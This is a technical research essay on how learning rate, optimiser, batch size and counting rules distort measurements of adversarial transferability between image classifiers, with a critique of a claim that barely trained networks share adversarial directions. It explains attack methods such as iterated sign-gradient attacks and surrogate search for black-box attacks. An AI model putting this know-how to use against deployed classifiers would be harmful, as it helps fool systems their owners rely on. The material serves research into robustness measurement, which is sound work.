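# How training settings distort measurements of adversarial transferability

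## What does a transferability result measure, and where do training settings enter?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research on the subject uses image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes and are now almost always neural networks. Changing each pixel's brightness by a few levels can make a classifier mislabel a photograph it had classified correctly, though a person will hardly see the change.

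In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) recount the finding that networks with different architectures, trained on different parts of the data, frequently misclassify the same adversarial example. The surrogate is the network on which the attacker computes the example, and the target is the separate network that receives it. Transferability is the degree to which examples made on a surrogate also fool a target. An attacker with no access to a company's classifier can therefore train a surrogate and send the classifier examples that fool the surrogate. Transferability also interests people who aren't planning an attack, because two networks that fail on the same altered images presumably have something in common.

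Experimenters report transferability as a percentage, which depends partly on how fast, for how long and with which algorithm they trained the two networks. The reason lies in how attacks and training work, two processes that have much in common.

### How an attack computes an adversarial example

A classifier takes an image x and assigns a probability to each class. The loss L(x, y) rises as the probability of the correct class y falls. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of that probability. The input gradient, ∇ₓL(x, y), is the vector of rates at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. Its direction, called the adversarial direction, is the one in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest.

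A perturbation limit ε caps the change. In the most common version (the ℓ∞ limit) no single pixel value may move by more than ε; the ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change instead. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, which is why papers quote limits such as 4/255 or 16/255. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simplest attack under the ℓ∞ limit, the fast gradient sign method:

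x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Each pixel value moves up or down by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. The proposed explanation for why such a small change is enough is that its effects add up across the inputs. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the change shifts the output by εmn, and even a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 inputs.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step with a small step size α, computing a fresh gradient each time:

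x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))}

Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of the original. None of these methods guarantees a misclassification, so an attack produces only candidate adversarial examples, some of which fail even on the surrogate.

Iterating an attack makes it stronger against the surrogate but often weaker against other models. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) attacked one ImageNet classifier, Inception v3 (the surrogate), and tested the resulting images on another, Inception v4 (the target). The single-step method fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and the target on 28.2%, while the iterated method fooled them on 100% and 22.8%. To improve transfer, they added momentum, which makes each step follow a running sum of past gradients so that one odd gradient cannot misdirect the attack. This kept the success rate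 on the surrogate at 100% and raised it on the target to 48.8%.

All of these attacks are untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success. A targeted attack tries to lower the loss for one particular wrong class. ("Target" on its own always means the second network here, not the class.) Targeted attacks transfer much less readily. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that at a limit of 4/255 most attacks achieved almost no targeted transfer. They also distrust untargeted results at 16/255, a limit many benchmarks use, because a change that large may damage the image enough to confuse any classifier, whether or not the two networks share an adversarial direction.

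### How training works, and what it leaves open

Training uses the same calculus with the roles exchanged. An attack holds the network fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, to lower it. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD) the computer draws a random batch of images, averages the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights θ, and takes a step against it. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, write the step as follows:

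gₜ = (average gradient over the batch) + λθₜ
vₜ = μvₜ₋₁ + gₜ
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηvₜ

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Weight decay λ pulls every weight towards zero, and momentum μ carries over part of the previous step, much as in Dong and colleagues' attack. An epoch is one pass through the training images. Most experimenters also lower the learning rate during training, following a schedule. In *Going Further*, for example, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) divide it by ten at epochs 50 and 100 of 150. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training, and early stopping means using a checkpoint from before the end. The training settings are all the choices made before training: learning rate and schedule, batch size, optimiser, momentum, weight decay and number of epochs.

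These settings affect one another. If successive gradients agree, a momentum of 0.9 builds v up to ten times a single gradient and a momentum of 0.99 to a hundred times, so raising the momentum also lengthens the steps. Batch size changes the number of updates in each epoch. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. If a fifth of them are held back for validation, an epoch takes 313 updates at batch size 128 and 20 at 2,048, the largest size Zimmer and Karame try. Two networks trained for 200 epochs may therefore have received very different numbers of updates, about 62,600 for one and 4,000 for the other.

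The optimiser matters for a similar reason. Adam, the main alternative to SGD, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) shows that the size of the gradient cancels out on the first step, so every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by almost exactly the learning rate. Under SGD, each weight would move by the learning rate times its gradient, which is usually far less, so a learning rate of 0.001 is not the same setting under the two optimisers.

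Two properties of the trained network may link training settings to transferability. Sharpness is how steeply the training loss rises when the weights move slightly. Input smoothness is how slowly the input gradient changes as the image changes. Researchers commonly measure both by curvature, using the weights for sharpness and the pixels for input smoothness. Zimmer and Karame treat settings that lead to a less sharp solution as also making the network respond more smoothly to its input. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had earlier found, in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), that this link exists but is marginal and unstable, so an explanation that relies on it needs separate evidence in each case.

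### Three measures, and a problem of counting

The transfer success rate is the share of transferred examples that the target misclassifies. Robust accuracy is the target's accuracy on those same examples, so a lower figure means the attack transferred better. Clean accuracy is the target's accuracy on unchanged images. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports robust accuracy averaged over 32 surrogate-target pairs on 2,000 images. Success rate and robust accuracy are sure to add up to 100% only when both are measured on the same images.

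Suppose two targets classify the same 1,000 images before and after an attack. Target A classifies 900 correctly before the attack and 400 after it. Target B classifies 700 correctly before and 350 after. Assume that images misclassified before the attack stay misclassified.

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 900 | 700 |
| Correct after the attack | 400 | 350 |
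| Errors after the attack, all 1,000 images | 60% | 65% |
| Errors after the attack, images first classified correctly | 55.6% | 50% |

B looks more vulnerable over all images, but A looks more vulnerable over the images that each target classified correctly before the attack. The attack is the same in both rows. B misclassified 300 images even without it, and the first count includes those errors as attack successes.

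Papers use both kinds of count. The benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides by all adversarial examples. Wang, Zheng and colleagues keep only images that every system under comparison classifies correctly before the attack. Zhang and colleagues count a success only when both surrogate and target are right before the attack and wrong after it. Zimmer and Karame's formula for robust accuracy measures whether the target's prediction stayed the same, rather than whether it was correct. If B's 300 errors all keep their old wrong label, they count as resisted attacks under this formula, and the success rates are 50% for A and 35% for B.

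For a study of training settings this is more than bookkeeping, because the settings change clean accuracy too. A badly trained target brings more errors of its own, and a count over all images will make it look easier to attack. (Which images an experiment ought to count is a question of design, taken up later.)

Even with an agreed rule, the sample of images strongly affects the result. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained a surrogate and 100 targets on handwritten digits with the same data, architecture and algorithm, varying only the random initial weights. They made 100 different adversarial examples from each of 1,000 digit images and recorded what share of the targets each example fooled. The standard deviation of this share averaged 0.02 among examples made from the same image and was 0.18 across all examples. Whether an example transferred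 therefore depended far more on the original image than on which of the 100 alterations was applied to it.

The third measure looks at the networks' gradients and needs no attack at all. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two input gradients on the same image:

cos φ = (∇ₓL_S · ∇ₓL_T) / (‖∇ₓL_S‖ ‖∇ₓL_T‖)

where S is the surrogate and T the target. A value of 1 means the same adversarial direction. At 0 the directions are perpendicular, as two random directions in thousands of dimensions very nearly are, and below 0 a small step that raises the surrogate's loss lowers the target's.

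A high cosine is still not a successful attack. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what a small step under an ℓ2 limit, taken along the surrogate's gradient, does to the target:

increase in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖∇ₓL_T‖ · cos φ

The cosine is one of three factors that determine how much the target's loss rises, along with ε and the length of the target's input gradient. Suppose ε is 0.5, the cosine is 0.4, and two targets both start with a loss of 0.1, which means they give the correct class a probability of about 90%. If the first target's gradient has length 10, its loss rises by 2 and the probability falls to about 12%, which in most cases means a misclassification. If the second target's gradient has length 1, its loss rises by only 0.2 and the probability is still 74%, so the attack fails even though the gradient similarity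 is the same.

Training settings can produce such a difference. In a network trained to tell eights from nines, Demontis and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made the input gradients smaller and the network harder to attack. The approximation also assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant over the step. This assumption becomes less safe as the limit grows or input smoothness falls. Accordingly, Zhang and colleagues' lower bound on transferability includes the two networks' clean errors and input smoothness as well as their gradient similarity.

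The cosine also cannot stand in for the success rate because it is the same in both directions, whereas transfer depends on which network the examples were made on. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one that had also trained on adversarial examples. Examples made on the ordinary network gave the adversarially trained one an error rate of 19.6%, while examples made on the adversarially trained network gave the ordinary one an error rate of 40.9%. A transfer success rate is specific to the source network, the target network, the attack, the perturbation limit and the set of images.

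### Three places where training settings enter

Training settings enter first through the surrogate. Gubri and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 and used it to attack ten fixed targets. The fully trained surrogate gave an average success rate of 56%, while an earlier checkpoint of the same kind of network gave 70%. The targets were the same, so the 14-point difference does not measure their vulnerability.

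Training settings also enter through the target. Zimmer and Karame kept their surrogates fixed and varied the target's learning rate. Lowering it from 0.1, their default, to 0.0001 raised a single network's robust accuracy from about zero to 48% and reduced its clean accuracy from 95% to 83%. Someone who tested only one of these targets would have judged the attack either highly effective or mediocre, depending on the learning rate.

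The third influence is how closely the two networks match, which is the easiest to overlook because it is a property of the pair rather than of either network. When Gubri and colleagues varied the surrogate's weight decay, the best value was the one used to train the target. With a different target value, the best surrogate value might have been different too. An experiment that tries several surrogate settings against a single target therefore can't show whether a setting makes good surrogates in general or merely resembles the target's. Changing a setting in both networks at once doesn't solve the problem, because it keeps them matched but alters both the surrogate and the target. In such a design each influence is a confound for the others, meaning that it varies along with the one under study and could produce the same result. BenShmuel adds another possible influence, early transferability,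 which is his name for the alignment of two networks' adversarial directions within the first few steps of training.

### Two purposes of measurement

How tightly an experimenter should control training settings depends on the purpose of the measurement. One purpose is to estimate what a capable attacker could achieve. Such an attacker will choose whatever surrogate, training settings and attack work best. The experimenter should therefore keep the target as its owner would deploy it and search over surrogates as hard as the attacker would. A fixed default surrogate gives too low an estimate. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), letting the attacker choose whether the surrogate had a defence against adversarial examples, instead of requiring an undefended one, multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and by 2.15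 on ImageNet.

However, the search has to use only information the attacker would have. Gubri and colleagues chose their early checkpoint using separate images and a separate set of targets, because an attacker without access to the real target could not have tuned against it. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on models whose internals the attacker cannot see, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) add that comparisons should give each attack equal running time rather than an equal number of steps, because time is what limits a real attacker.

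The other purpose is to study what networks have in common. Gubri and colleagues also use transferability this way, as a proxy for how similar two networks' internal representations are. Searching for the best surrogate undermines this kind of study, because a high transfer rate may then reflect the search rather than what the networks share. The experimenter wants to use a simple attack, hold every setting fixed except the one being studied, and account for how easy the target is to fool. Wang, Zheng and colleagues choose a simple attack for this reason. When their targets differ in robustness, they also divide the transfer success rate by the success rate of the same attack computed directly on the target. A real attacker who found training settings that strengthen early alignment would use them, but BenShmuel worries that, in this second kind of study, researchers who train both networks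 themselves may choose such settings and then report the result as a property of neural networks in general.

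## Can two barely trained networks already share adversarial directions?

Before training, two networks with independent random weights have unrelated adversarial directions. In a 2022 preprint, BenShmuel reported that these directions can converge within a few training steps, before either network classifies better than chance. By contrast, two networks usually need several epochs to learn to recognise the same things in photographs.

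### The experiment

BenShmuel trained pairs of networks on two-class tasks, mostly cats against dogs from CIFAR-10. Each network had its own random initial weights and saw the training images in its own random order, so in the first steps the two trained on different images. After every step, he computed both networks' adversarial directions on 100 test images and averaged the angle between the two directions. He also tracked test accuracy, which starts at 50% with two classes.

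In the main case, both networks were deep and fully connected, so each neuron took input from every neuron in the previous layer. He trained them with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128. The angle began near 90° and fell below 40° after one training step. Accuracy was still 50% at that point, and it started to rise at step 3 in one network and step 10 in the other.

The angle also fell for convolutional networks, whose neurons each respond to a small patch of the image, and for a pair of VGG11 networks trained to distinguish goldfish from white sharks in ImageNet with batches of only 16. Further experiments paired a shallow network with a deep one. RMSprop, an optimiser related to Adam, also produced the effect, while SGD produced a smaller one and needed a higher learning rate. BenShmuel adds that the alignment is strongest when the two networks have similar training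 settings.

### What chance would produce

To judge an angle of 40° one needs to know what unrelated directions would give. Take two unit vectors a and b, drawn at random in n dimensions, and rotate the axes so that a = (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine of the angle between them is then just b₁, the first coordinate of b. Since b has length 1,

b₁² + b₂² + … + bₙ² = 1

and no coordinate is special, so each squared coordinate averages 1/n. The cosine therefore has a typical size of 1/√n. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is a cosine of 0.018 and an angle of about 89°.

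Large departures from this are very rare. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average. Here it implies that the squared cosine reaches t/n with probability at most 1/t. This bound puts the probability of an angle of 70° or less below 0.3%, and the true probability is far lower. When BenShmuel simulated 100,000 random pairs, the smallest angle was 85.29°.

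If adversarial directions spread evenly over all 3,072 dimensions, coincidence can't explain an angle of 40°. They may not spread evenly, and whether they do affects how some of his other measurements should be read.

### How one step could align two networks

BenShmuel's explanation concerns the first layer, where neuron j computes a weighted sum wⱼ · x of the pixel values. Write δⱼ(x) for the rate at which the loss changes as that sum rises. The chain rule then gives two formulas:

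∂L/∂wⱼ = average over the batch of δⱼ(x) x

∇ₓL = Σⱼ δⱼ(x) wⱼ

According to the first, training changes each neuron's weights by a weighted sum of the training images. According to the second, the adversarial direction is a weighted sum of the neurons' weight vectors. Anything the training images have in common can therefore pass into the weights and then into the adversarial direction.

BenShmuel gave each network one SGD step on a different batch of 30 images and compared the changes in the neurons' weights. The average angle between two neurons' changes was 73° to 75° when the neurons were in the same network and 74° to 76° when they were in different networks. He then took a step so large that the initial weights became negligible. After that step, the adversarial direction was on average 66° to 73° from the neurons' weight vectors, whereas he would have expected 89°.

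These angles look too close to 90° to produce one below 40°. But the input gradient adds up many weight vectors, and addition strengthens whatever they share. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, worked out the first step for a network with one hidden layer, in which neuron j contributes to the output with weight aⱼ. They proved that the first gradient step moves all the neurons' weight vectors along nearly the same line:

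wⱼ → wⱼ + c aⱼ v,  where v = average of y x over the training images

Here y is the image's label, for example +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and c grows with the learning rate. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) gives the same formula for v. Each network has its own random aⱼ, but v depends only on the data.

The gradient of the output with respect to the input is roughly proportional to Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ, and the step adds c(Σⱼ aⱼ²)v to this sum. Each aⱼ enters twice, once when the step changes the neuron's weights and once when the neuron contributes to the output, so its random sign cancels and all the neurons push the gradient towards v. The contributions from the initial weights have random signs and largely cancel. Two networks with unrelated initial weights can therefore end up with much the same adversarial direction, provided the step is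 large enough and v is similar for both.

### Why Adam needs only one step

Adam makes the first step large. Its running averages of each weight's gradient g and of g², written V and S here, both start at zero. With the usual constants of 0.9 and 0.999, the first update makes them

V = 0.1g,  S = 0.001g²

Because the zero start makes both averages too small, Adam divides V by 1 − 0.9 and S by 1 − 0.999, which restores g and g². The change in the weight is then

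−η · g/√(g²) = −η · sign(g)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSprop also divides by a running average but usually leaves out the correction, so with its common constant of 0.99 its first step is about ten times the learning rate.

Whether a step of size η is large depends on the size of the weights it changes. BenShmuel does not state how he initialised his networks. By default, the PyTorch library draws the weights of a fully connected layer with n inputs uniformly from the range −1/√n to 1/√n. For 3,072 inputs, the range is ±0.018 and the standard deviation is 0.0104. With these weights, one Adam step at a learning rate of 0.01 changes each weight by about the size of a typical weight, while a step at 0.0001 changes it by a hundredth of that. Under SGD, a gradient entry of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01 give a change of 0.00001, about a thousandth of the standard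 deviation. SGD would need a learning rate of 10 to match the Adam step at 0.01.

A simple model shows how these sizes affect the angle. Suppose each network has 100 hidden neurons with no activation function, their output weights have equal size and random signs, and both networks move along the same direction. In the input gradient, the 100 shared changes add up in full, while the 100 initial weight vectors partly cancel, so their sum is only about √100 = 10 times as long as one of them. If each weight moves by r standard deviations, the shared part is 10r times as long as the random part, and the cosine between the two networks' gradients is (10r)²/(1 + (10r)²).

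| First step | Movement of each weight, in standard deviations | Angle between the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | 0.96 | 8° |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 0.096 | 61° |
| Adam, learning rate 0.0001 | 0.0096 | 89.5° |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, gradient entries of 0.001 | 0.00096 | 90° |

Real pairs of networks won't align this well, because different batches give different versions of v. But the model explains why a learning rate of 0.001, which changes each weight by only a tenth of its typical size, can move the angle between the gradients well away from 90°. It also suggests that lower learning rates mainly delay alignment rather than prevent it, at least while successive steps point in the same direction, because a hundred steps of 0.0001 then go as far as one step of 0.01.

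### What the two updates have in common

In a two-class task with equal numbers of each class, v is half the difference between the average cat and the average dog. Other research also finds that early learning relies on class averages. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) shows that the direction of a single-layer perceptron's weights at first depends only on the mean of each class. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested modern image networks on CIFAR-10. They edited pictures so that each pixel's values followed the distribution of another class, while a person could still recognise the object. Between roughly step 16 and step 4,096, the networks tended to assign the edited pictures to the new class, most often around step 512. The edits used only class statistics, not any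 network's gradients, and they worked on several architectures. However, they were not limited to small perturbations, and they took effect much later than BenShmuel's first step, perhaps partly because most of these networks trained with a learning rate that rose over the first 2,000 steps.

But the first step uses only one batch, which gives a poor estimate of the difference between class averages. Ba and colleagues assume that pixel values are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. If the labels of such inputs follow a simple linear rule, and v's true part is scaled to length 1, a batch of 128 adds random error of length √(3072/128), or about 4.9. The versions of v in two networks trained on separate batches would then have a cosine of about 0.04, or an angle of 88°. On data of this kind BenShmuel would have seen almost no alignment after one step, so some property of photographs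 must account for the rest of the measured alignment.

One candidate is the average image. Pixel values are never negative, so unless the experimenter centres them by subtracting their average, all photographs share a large common component. Suppose a batch happens to hold 70 cats and 58 dogs. Then

v = ½ (average cat − average dog) + 0.09 × (average image)

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5, and the two class averages differ by 0.02 in a typical pixel, the first term has length 0.55 and the second has length 2.6. The term from an ordinary batch imbalance is therefore almost five times as long as the term from the difference between cats and dogs.

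A network's initial preference for one class could have the same effect. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that networks first learn the best answer they can give regardless of the input. For equal numbers of cats and dogs, that is 50% for each. A network that initially favours cats has to lower its cat output on every picture, and it can do this by shifting its weights along the average image. Accuracy stays at 50% because a constant answer is right half the time. The networks behind BenShmuel's flat accuracy curves could therefore already have learned something, though not how to tell cats from dogs.

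To test the role of shared image content directly, Rubruck and colleagues trained convolutional networks without bias terms (adjustable constants that would let a network shift its output without using the image). On ordinary handwritten digits, these networks still moved towards the constant answer early in training. They stopped doing so when each class of digit was placed in a separate region of a larger image, so that the classes no longer had any lit pixels in common. CIFAR-10 photographs have a dominant common component much like that of the ordinary digits.

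Adam could make this component even more important. If δⱼ has the same sign for every picture in the batch and no pixel value is negative, all 3,072 entries of the neuron's gradient have the same sign or are zero. Adam then changes almost all of that neuron's weights by the same amount, which adds a direction that uniformly brightens or darkens the picture. Two networks could share this direction exactly, up to sign, after one step without having learned anything about animals. BenShmuel does not report whether he centred his inputs, so it is unclear how much of the fall to 40° this explains.

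Centring also matters to one of his bolder claims, that early transferability might appear even when the images are random noise. This is plausible for uncentred noise images, because they share an average. With centred noise and arbitrary labels, separate batches would have nothing systematic in common. He reports no experiment on noise.

Random error and class imbalance both shrink with the square root of the batch size, so going from 128 to 2,048 images cuts each to a quarter. A larger batch should strengthen any alignment that comes from class differences and weaken any that comes from a chance surplus of one class, such as cats. BenShmuel lists batch size among the settings that matter but never varies it alone. For instance, he ran the deep fully connected pair at a learning rate of 0.001 with batches of 128, and at 0.0001 with batches of 1,024.

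### What the angle conceals

If the average image dominates the first step, the sign of that step depends partly on chance, because it is determined by which class is more common in the batch or which class the network favoured at the start. Two networks could therefore move in opposite directions along the same line about half the time, and in those cases their adversarial directions would be close to 180° apart.

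BenShmuel's graphs can't show this because they don't distinguish positive from negative correlations. He notes that some correlations were negative, but he is interested only in departures from 90°, so he replaces every angle a above 90° with 180° − a. A pair at 140° therefore appears at 40°. Under Demontis and colleagues' approximation, a small step along the surrogate's gradient lowers the target's loss at 140° by as much as it would raise it at 40°. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) proposes training two networks to have opposed gradients as a defence against transfer, and proves that no perturbation combining the two gradients can lower both networks' confidence in the correct class. If the gradients were exactly opposed, at 180°, BenShmuel's graphs would show them at 0°, as if they were perfectly aligned.

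Folding also undermines the 89° benchmark. The changes to first-layer weights are sums of photographs, and photographs don't spread evenly over 3,072 dimensions. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so much of the variation lies along a few directions, such as overall brightness. By BenShmuel's formula, random directions in 16 dimensions have a typical folded angle of 75.5°. His measured angles of 73° to 76° between weight changes are what unrelated directions would give if they were spread over 11 to 17 dimensions. Keeping the sign of the cosine would distinguish shared directions from unrelated ones, because the cosines of unrelated directions average zero and those of shared directions do not. An angle below 40° is much harder to attribute to chance, because unrelated directions would typically give it only if they were spread over fewer than two dimensions. It is good evidence that the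 two networks' gradients lay close to a common line, but weak evidence that they pointed the same way along it.

Averaging over 100 images adds little evidence when one large step dominates the first layer, because the adversarial direction then lies along nearly the same line for every image. The average is little more than one observation of one pair of networks. It would be more useful to know how the signed angle varies across many pairs.

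Even a signed angle is an imperfect guide to attack success. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that the cosine between gradients predicted transfer between differently defended versions of a small network almost perfectly. But *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that untargeted adversarial examples transferred between different ImageNet networks even though their gradients were almost perpendicular. It attributes this to the close alignment of the networks' decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes. A transfer success rate would have been of little use to BenShmuel in the first few training steps, when both networks misclassify half the images without any attack. But he could have measured how much a step along one network's gradient raised the other's loss, which doesn't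 require an accurate classifier and would have immediately revealed any opposed directions.

### Independent evidence

No one appears to have published a replication of BenShmuel's experiment. The closest support comes from research on the simple functions that networks learn early in training. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained networks by SGD with small steps on tasks such as telling animals from objects in CIFAR-10. A linear classifier could explain nearly all the early gain in accuracy. A linear classifier has the same gradient direction at every input, up to sign, so two networks that resemble the same linear classifier might share an adversarial direction.

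Two barely trained networks may resemble different linear classifiers. Several linear classifiers did equally well at separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, and Nakkiran and colleagues note that which one a network learns first could depend on its initial weights. They also warn that a network can agree with a linear classifier on most images and still have a very complicated decision boundary.

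In *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved the stronger result that, for networks with one hidden layer and centred inputs, the network's predictions early in training stay close to those of a linear model trained alongside it. The proof covers only typical inputs, however, and an adversarial direction depends on how the prediction changes as the image leaves the typical range. Hu and colleagues also chose initial weights that make the untrained network output exactly zero for every input, so it lacks the random initial gradient that BenShmuel's shared update had to overcome.

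Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, come closest to testing adversarial directions themselves. In the limit of infinite width and very small learning rates, a network's average behaviour during training follows a formula that depends on the architecture and training data but not on the particular random initial weights. They used this formula to compute adversarial directions without training a network, then trained wide networks to distinguish cars from planes in CIFAR-10. The computed gradients had high cosine similarity to the real ones throughout training. The computed attacks also reduced accuracy about as much as attacks made on the trained network itself, eventually to zero. Data and architecture alone can therefore determine an adversarial direction before training.

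It is still not a test of BenShmuel's mechanism. Tsilivis and Kempe kept learning rates small so that the weights stayed near their initial values, whereas in BenShmuel's account large steps outweigh those values. To match the formula, they also often subtracted the untrained network's output, so the subtraction, rather than training, removed the random part of the gradient. Their analysis also raises a doubt about early attacks. The patterns that such networks learn first look alike across architectures, which fits early alignment, but they also tend to be robust, so a small change to the image seldom reverses what they indicate. Early in training, two networks might therefore share a direction along which a small step rarely changes the answer.

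## Does early alignment last to the end of training?

BenShmuel also trained pairs of networks until their accuracy levelled off, to see whether alignment in the first steps has lasting consequences. He used a deep convolutional architecture, Adam and a batch size of 128, and changed only the learning rate, which was 0.01 for one pair and 0.0001 for another. He ran this comparison on aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, and again on cats and dogs. He chose these rates because the higher one aligns two networks strongly in the first steps and the lower one hardly aligns them.

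Final accuracy was about the same at both rates, but the adversarial directions were much more closely aligned at 0.01. He gives the long-run angles only as curves and reports no repeat runs with other initial weights. Both networks were accurate by then, so he could also have counted how many adversarial examples transferred, but he measured only angles.

He suggests that the similar weight changes of the first steps bring both networks close to the same local minimum, a set of weights from which any small change raises the training loss. The networks are then more likely to end with similar solutions, which might explain the difference. This explanation is also the basis for his warning that researchers may mistake the effects of their own settings for a general property of neural networks.

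The experiment can't establish the explanation, because the learning rate differed in every epoch, not just in the first few steps. Large steps late in training could have aligned the two networks even if they weren't aligned early on. The warning doesn't depend on the explanation, because two usable learning rates gave similar accuracy but very different alignment.

### Switching the learning rate

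To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could train each pair at one rate for the first steps and then either keep that rate or switch to the other.

| First steps | Rest of training | Prediction if the first steps decide | Prediction if the later rate decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | Close alignment | Close alignment |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | Close alignment | Weak alignment |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | Weak alignment | Close alignment |
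| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | Weak alignment | Weak alignment |

BenShmuel ran only the combinations that keep one rate throughout, where the predictions agree. The high-then-low combination is the more informative of the two that switch rates. Ten steps at 0.0001 barely move a network from its initial weights, so when the rate rises to 0.01, the next step has nearly the same effect as a first step at 0.01. A low-then-high pair might therefore align by BenShmuel's mechanism, only ten steps late. If a high-then-low pair is still closely aligned after many epochs at 0.0001, the first steps must have had a lasting effect.

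The experimenter also has to choose how many steps count as "first". With 10,000 training images in two classes, an epoch at batch size 128 takes 79 steps, so the experimenter might try switching after one step, ten steps and a full epoch.

The weights carry a less obvious complication across the switch. In BenShmuel's long-run network, batch normalisation follows every convolutional layer and rescales its outputs to a standard spread. Multiplying such a layer's weights by a constant leaves the network's predictions practically unchanged, so only the direction of the weights matters, and a step of a given length turns a long weight vector less than a short one. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled*, therefore track the effective learning rate,

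η_eff = η / r

where r is the length of the weight vector. A high rate in the first steps can make r much larger. In a layer with 4,608 inputs per neuron, PyTorch's default initial weights have a standard deviation of about 0.0085. Ten Adam steps at 0.01, all in the same direction, would move each weight by 0.1 and make the vector about twelve times as long. A later rate of 0.0001 would then turn these weights at a twelfth of the speed it has in a pair that started low, and the two pairs would no longer differ only in their first steps. The experimenter can avoid this by scaling each normalised layer back to its original length at the switch and restarting Adam's running averages, which also retain traces of the first stage.

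Even if a high initial learning rate has a lasting effect, early alignment may not be the cause. A control experiment could test this by giving each network a first step of the same size in its own random direction. If pairs of these networks end up just as closely aligned, the effect comes from the size of the step rather than its shared direction.

No one appears to have published this crossed experiment with transferability as the outcome. Gubri and colleagues found that the peak in a surrogate's transfer success rate moves with the epoch at which they lower the learning rate, so the learning rate later in training affects transfer. But all their surrogates started at a learning rate of 0.1, so their results don't show how the first steps affect it.

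Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) used the nearest design for image classifiers in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at each of many fixed learning rates until training stabilised, then continued from each resulting network at several low rates. The outcome depended on where the first rate lay relative to the convergence threshold, roughly the highest constant rate at which the network still fits its training data. When the first rate was just above the threshold, every later rate led to much the same solution. When it was far below, a much higher later rate could move the network to a different minimum. When it was far above, different later rates led to different minima. Neither rate alone determined the outcome in all cases, so the crossed experiment might well find that the effect of the first rate depends on the later one.

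Sadrtdinov and colleagues also give a reason why starting at a high learning rate might align adversarial directions in the long run. Networks that started at a rate just above the threshold relied mostly on image patterns of medium fineness, and still did after training at a low rate. Two networks that rely on the same patterns could well share adversarial directions. However, in an artificial task with sixteen equally useful features, networks trained at such rates concentrated on a few of them, and the choice could vary with the random initial weights, which would make two networks less alike. Sadrtdinov and colleagues also used a first stage far longer than BenShmuel's first steps, and they compared solutions that all branched from one partly trained network, whereas BenShmuel's networks had separate initial weights.

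### How far the first phase fixes the final network

Research on early training has measured accuracy, loss, curvature and internal representations, but not adversarial directions. Its results can make it more or less plausible that the first steps have a lasting effect on those directions, but they don't test this.

In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained a network fully, removed the weights closest to zero, returned the rest to their values at an earlier step, and trained again, repeating the cycle until few weights remained. When they returned the weights to their initial values, the smallest networks did badly. When they returned them to their values at step 500, less than 1% of the way through training, a network with 16.8% of its weights matched the full one. Using values from after step 2,000 brought almost no further gain. Something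 important to later learning therefore happens very early. It also seems to depend on the training task, because training first on random labels didn't help. If BenShmuel is right that early alignment can occur even on random noise, then early alignment is probably not the change that Frankle and colleagues detected.

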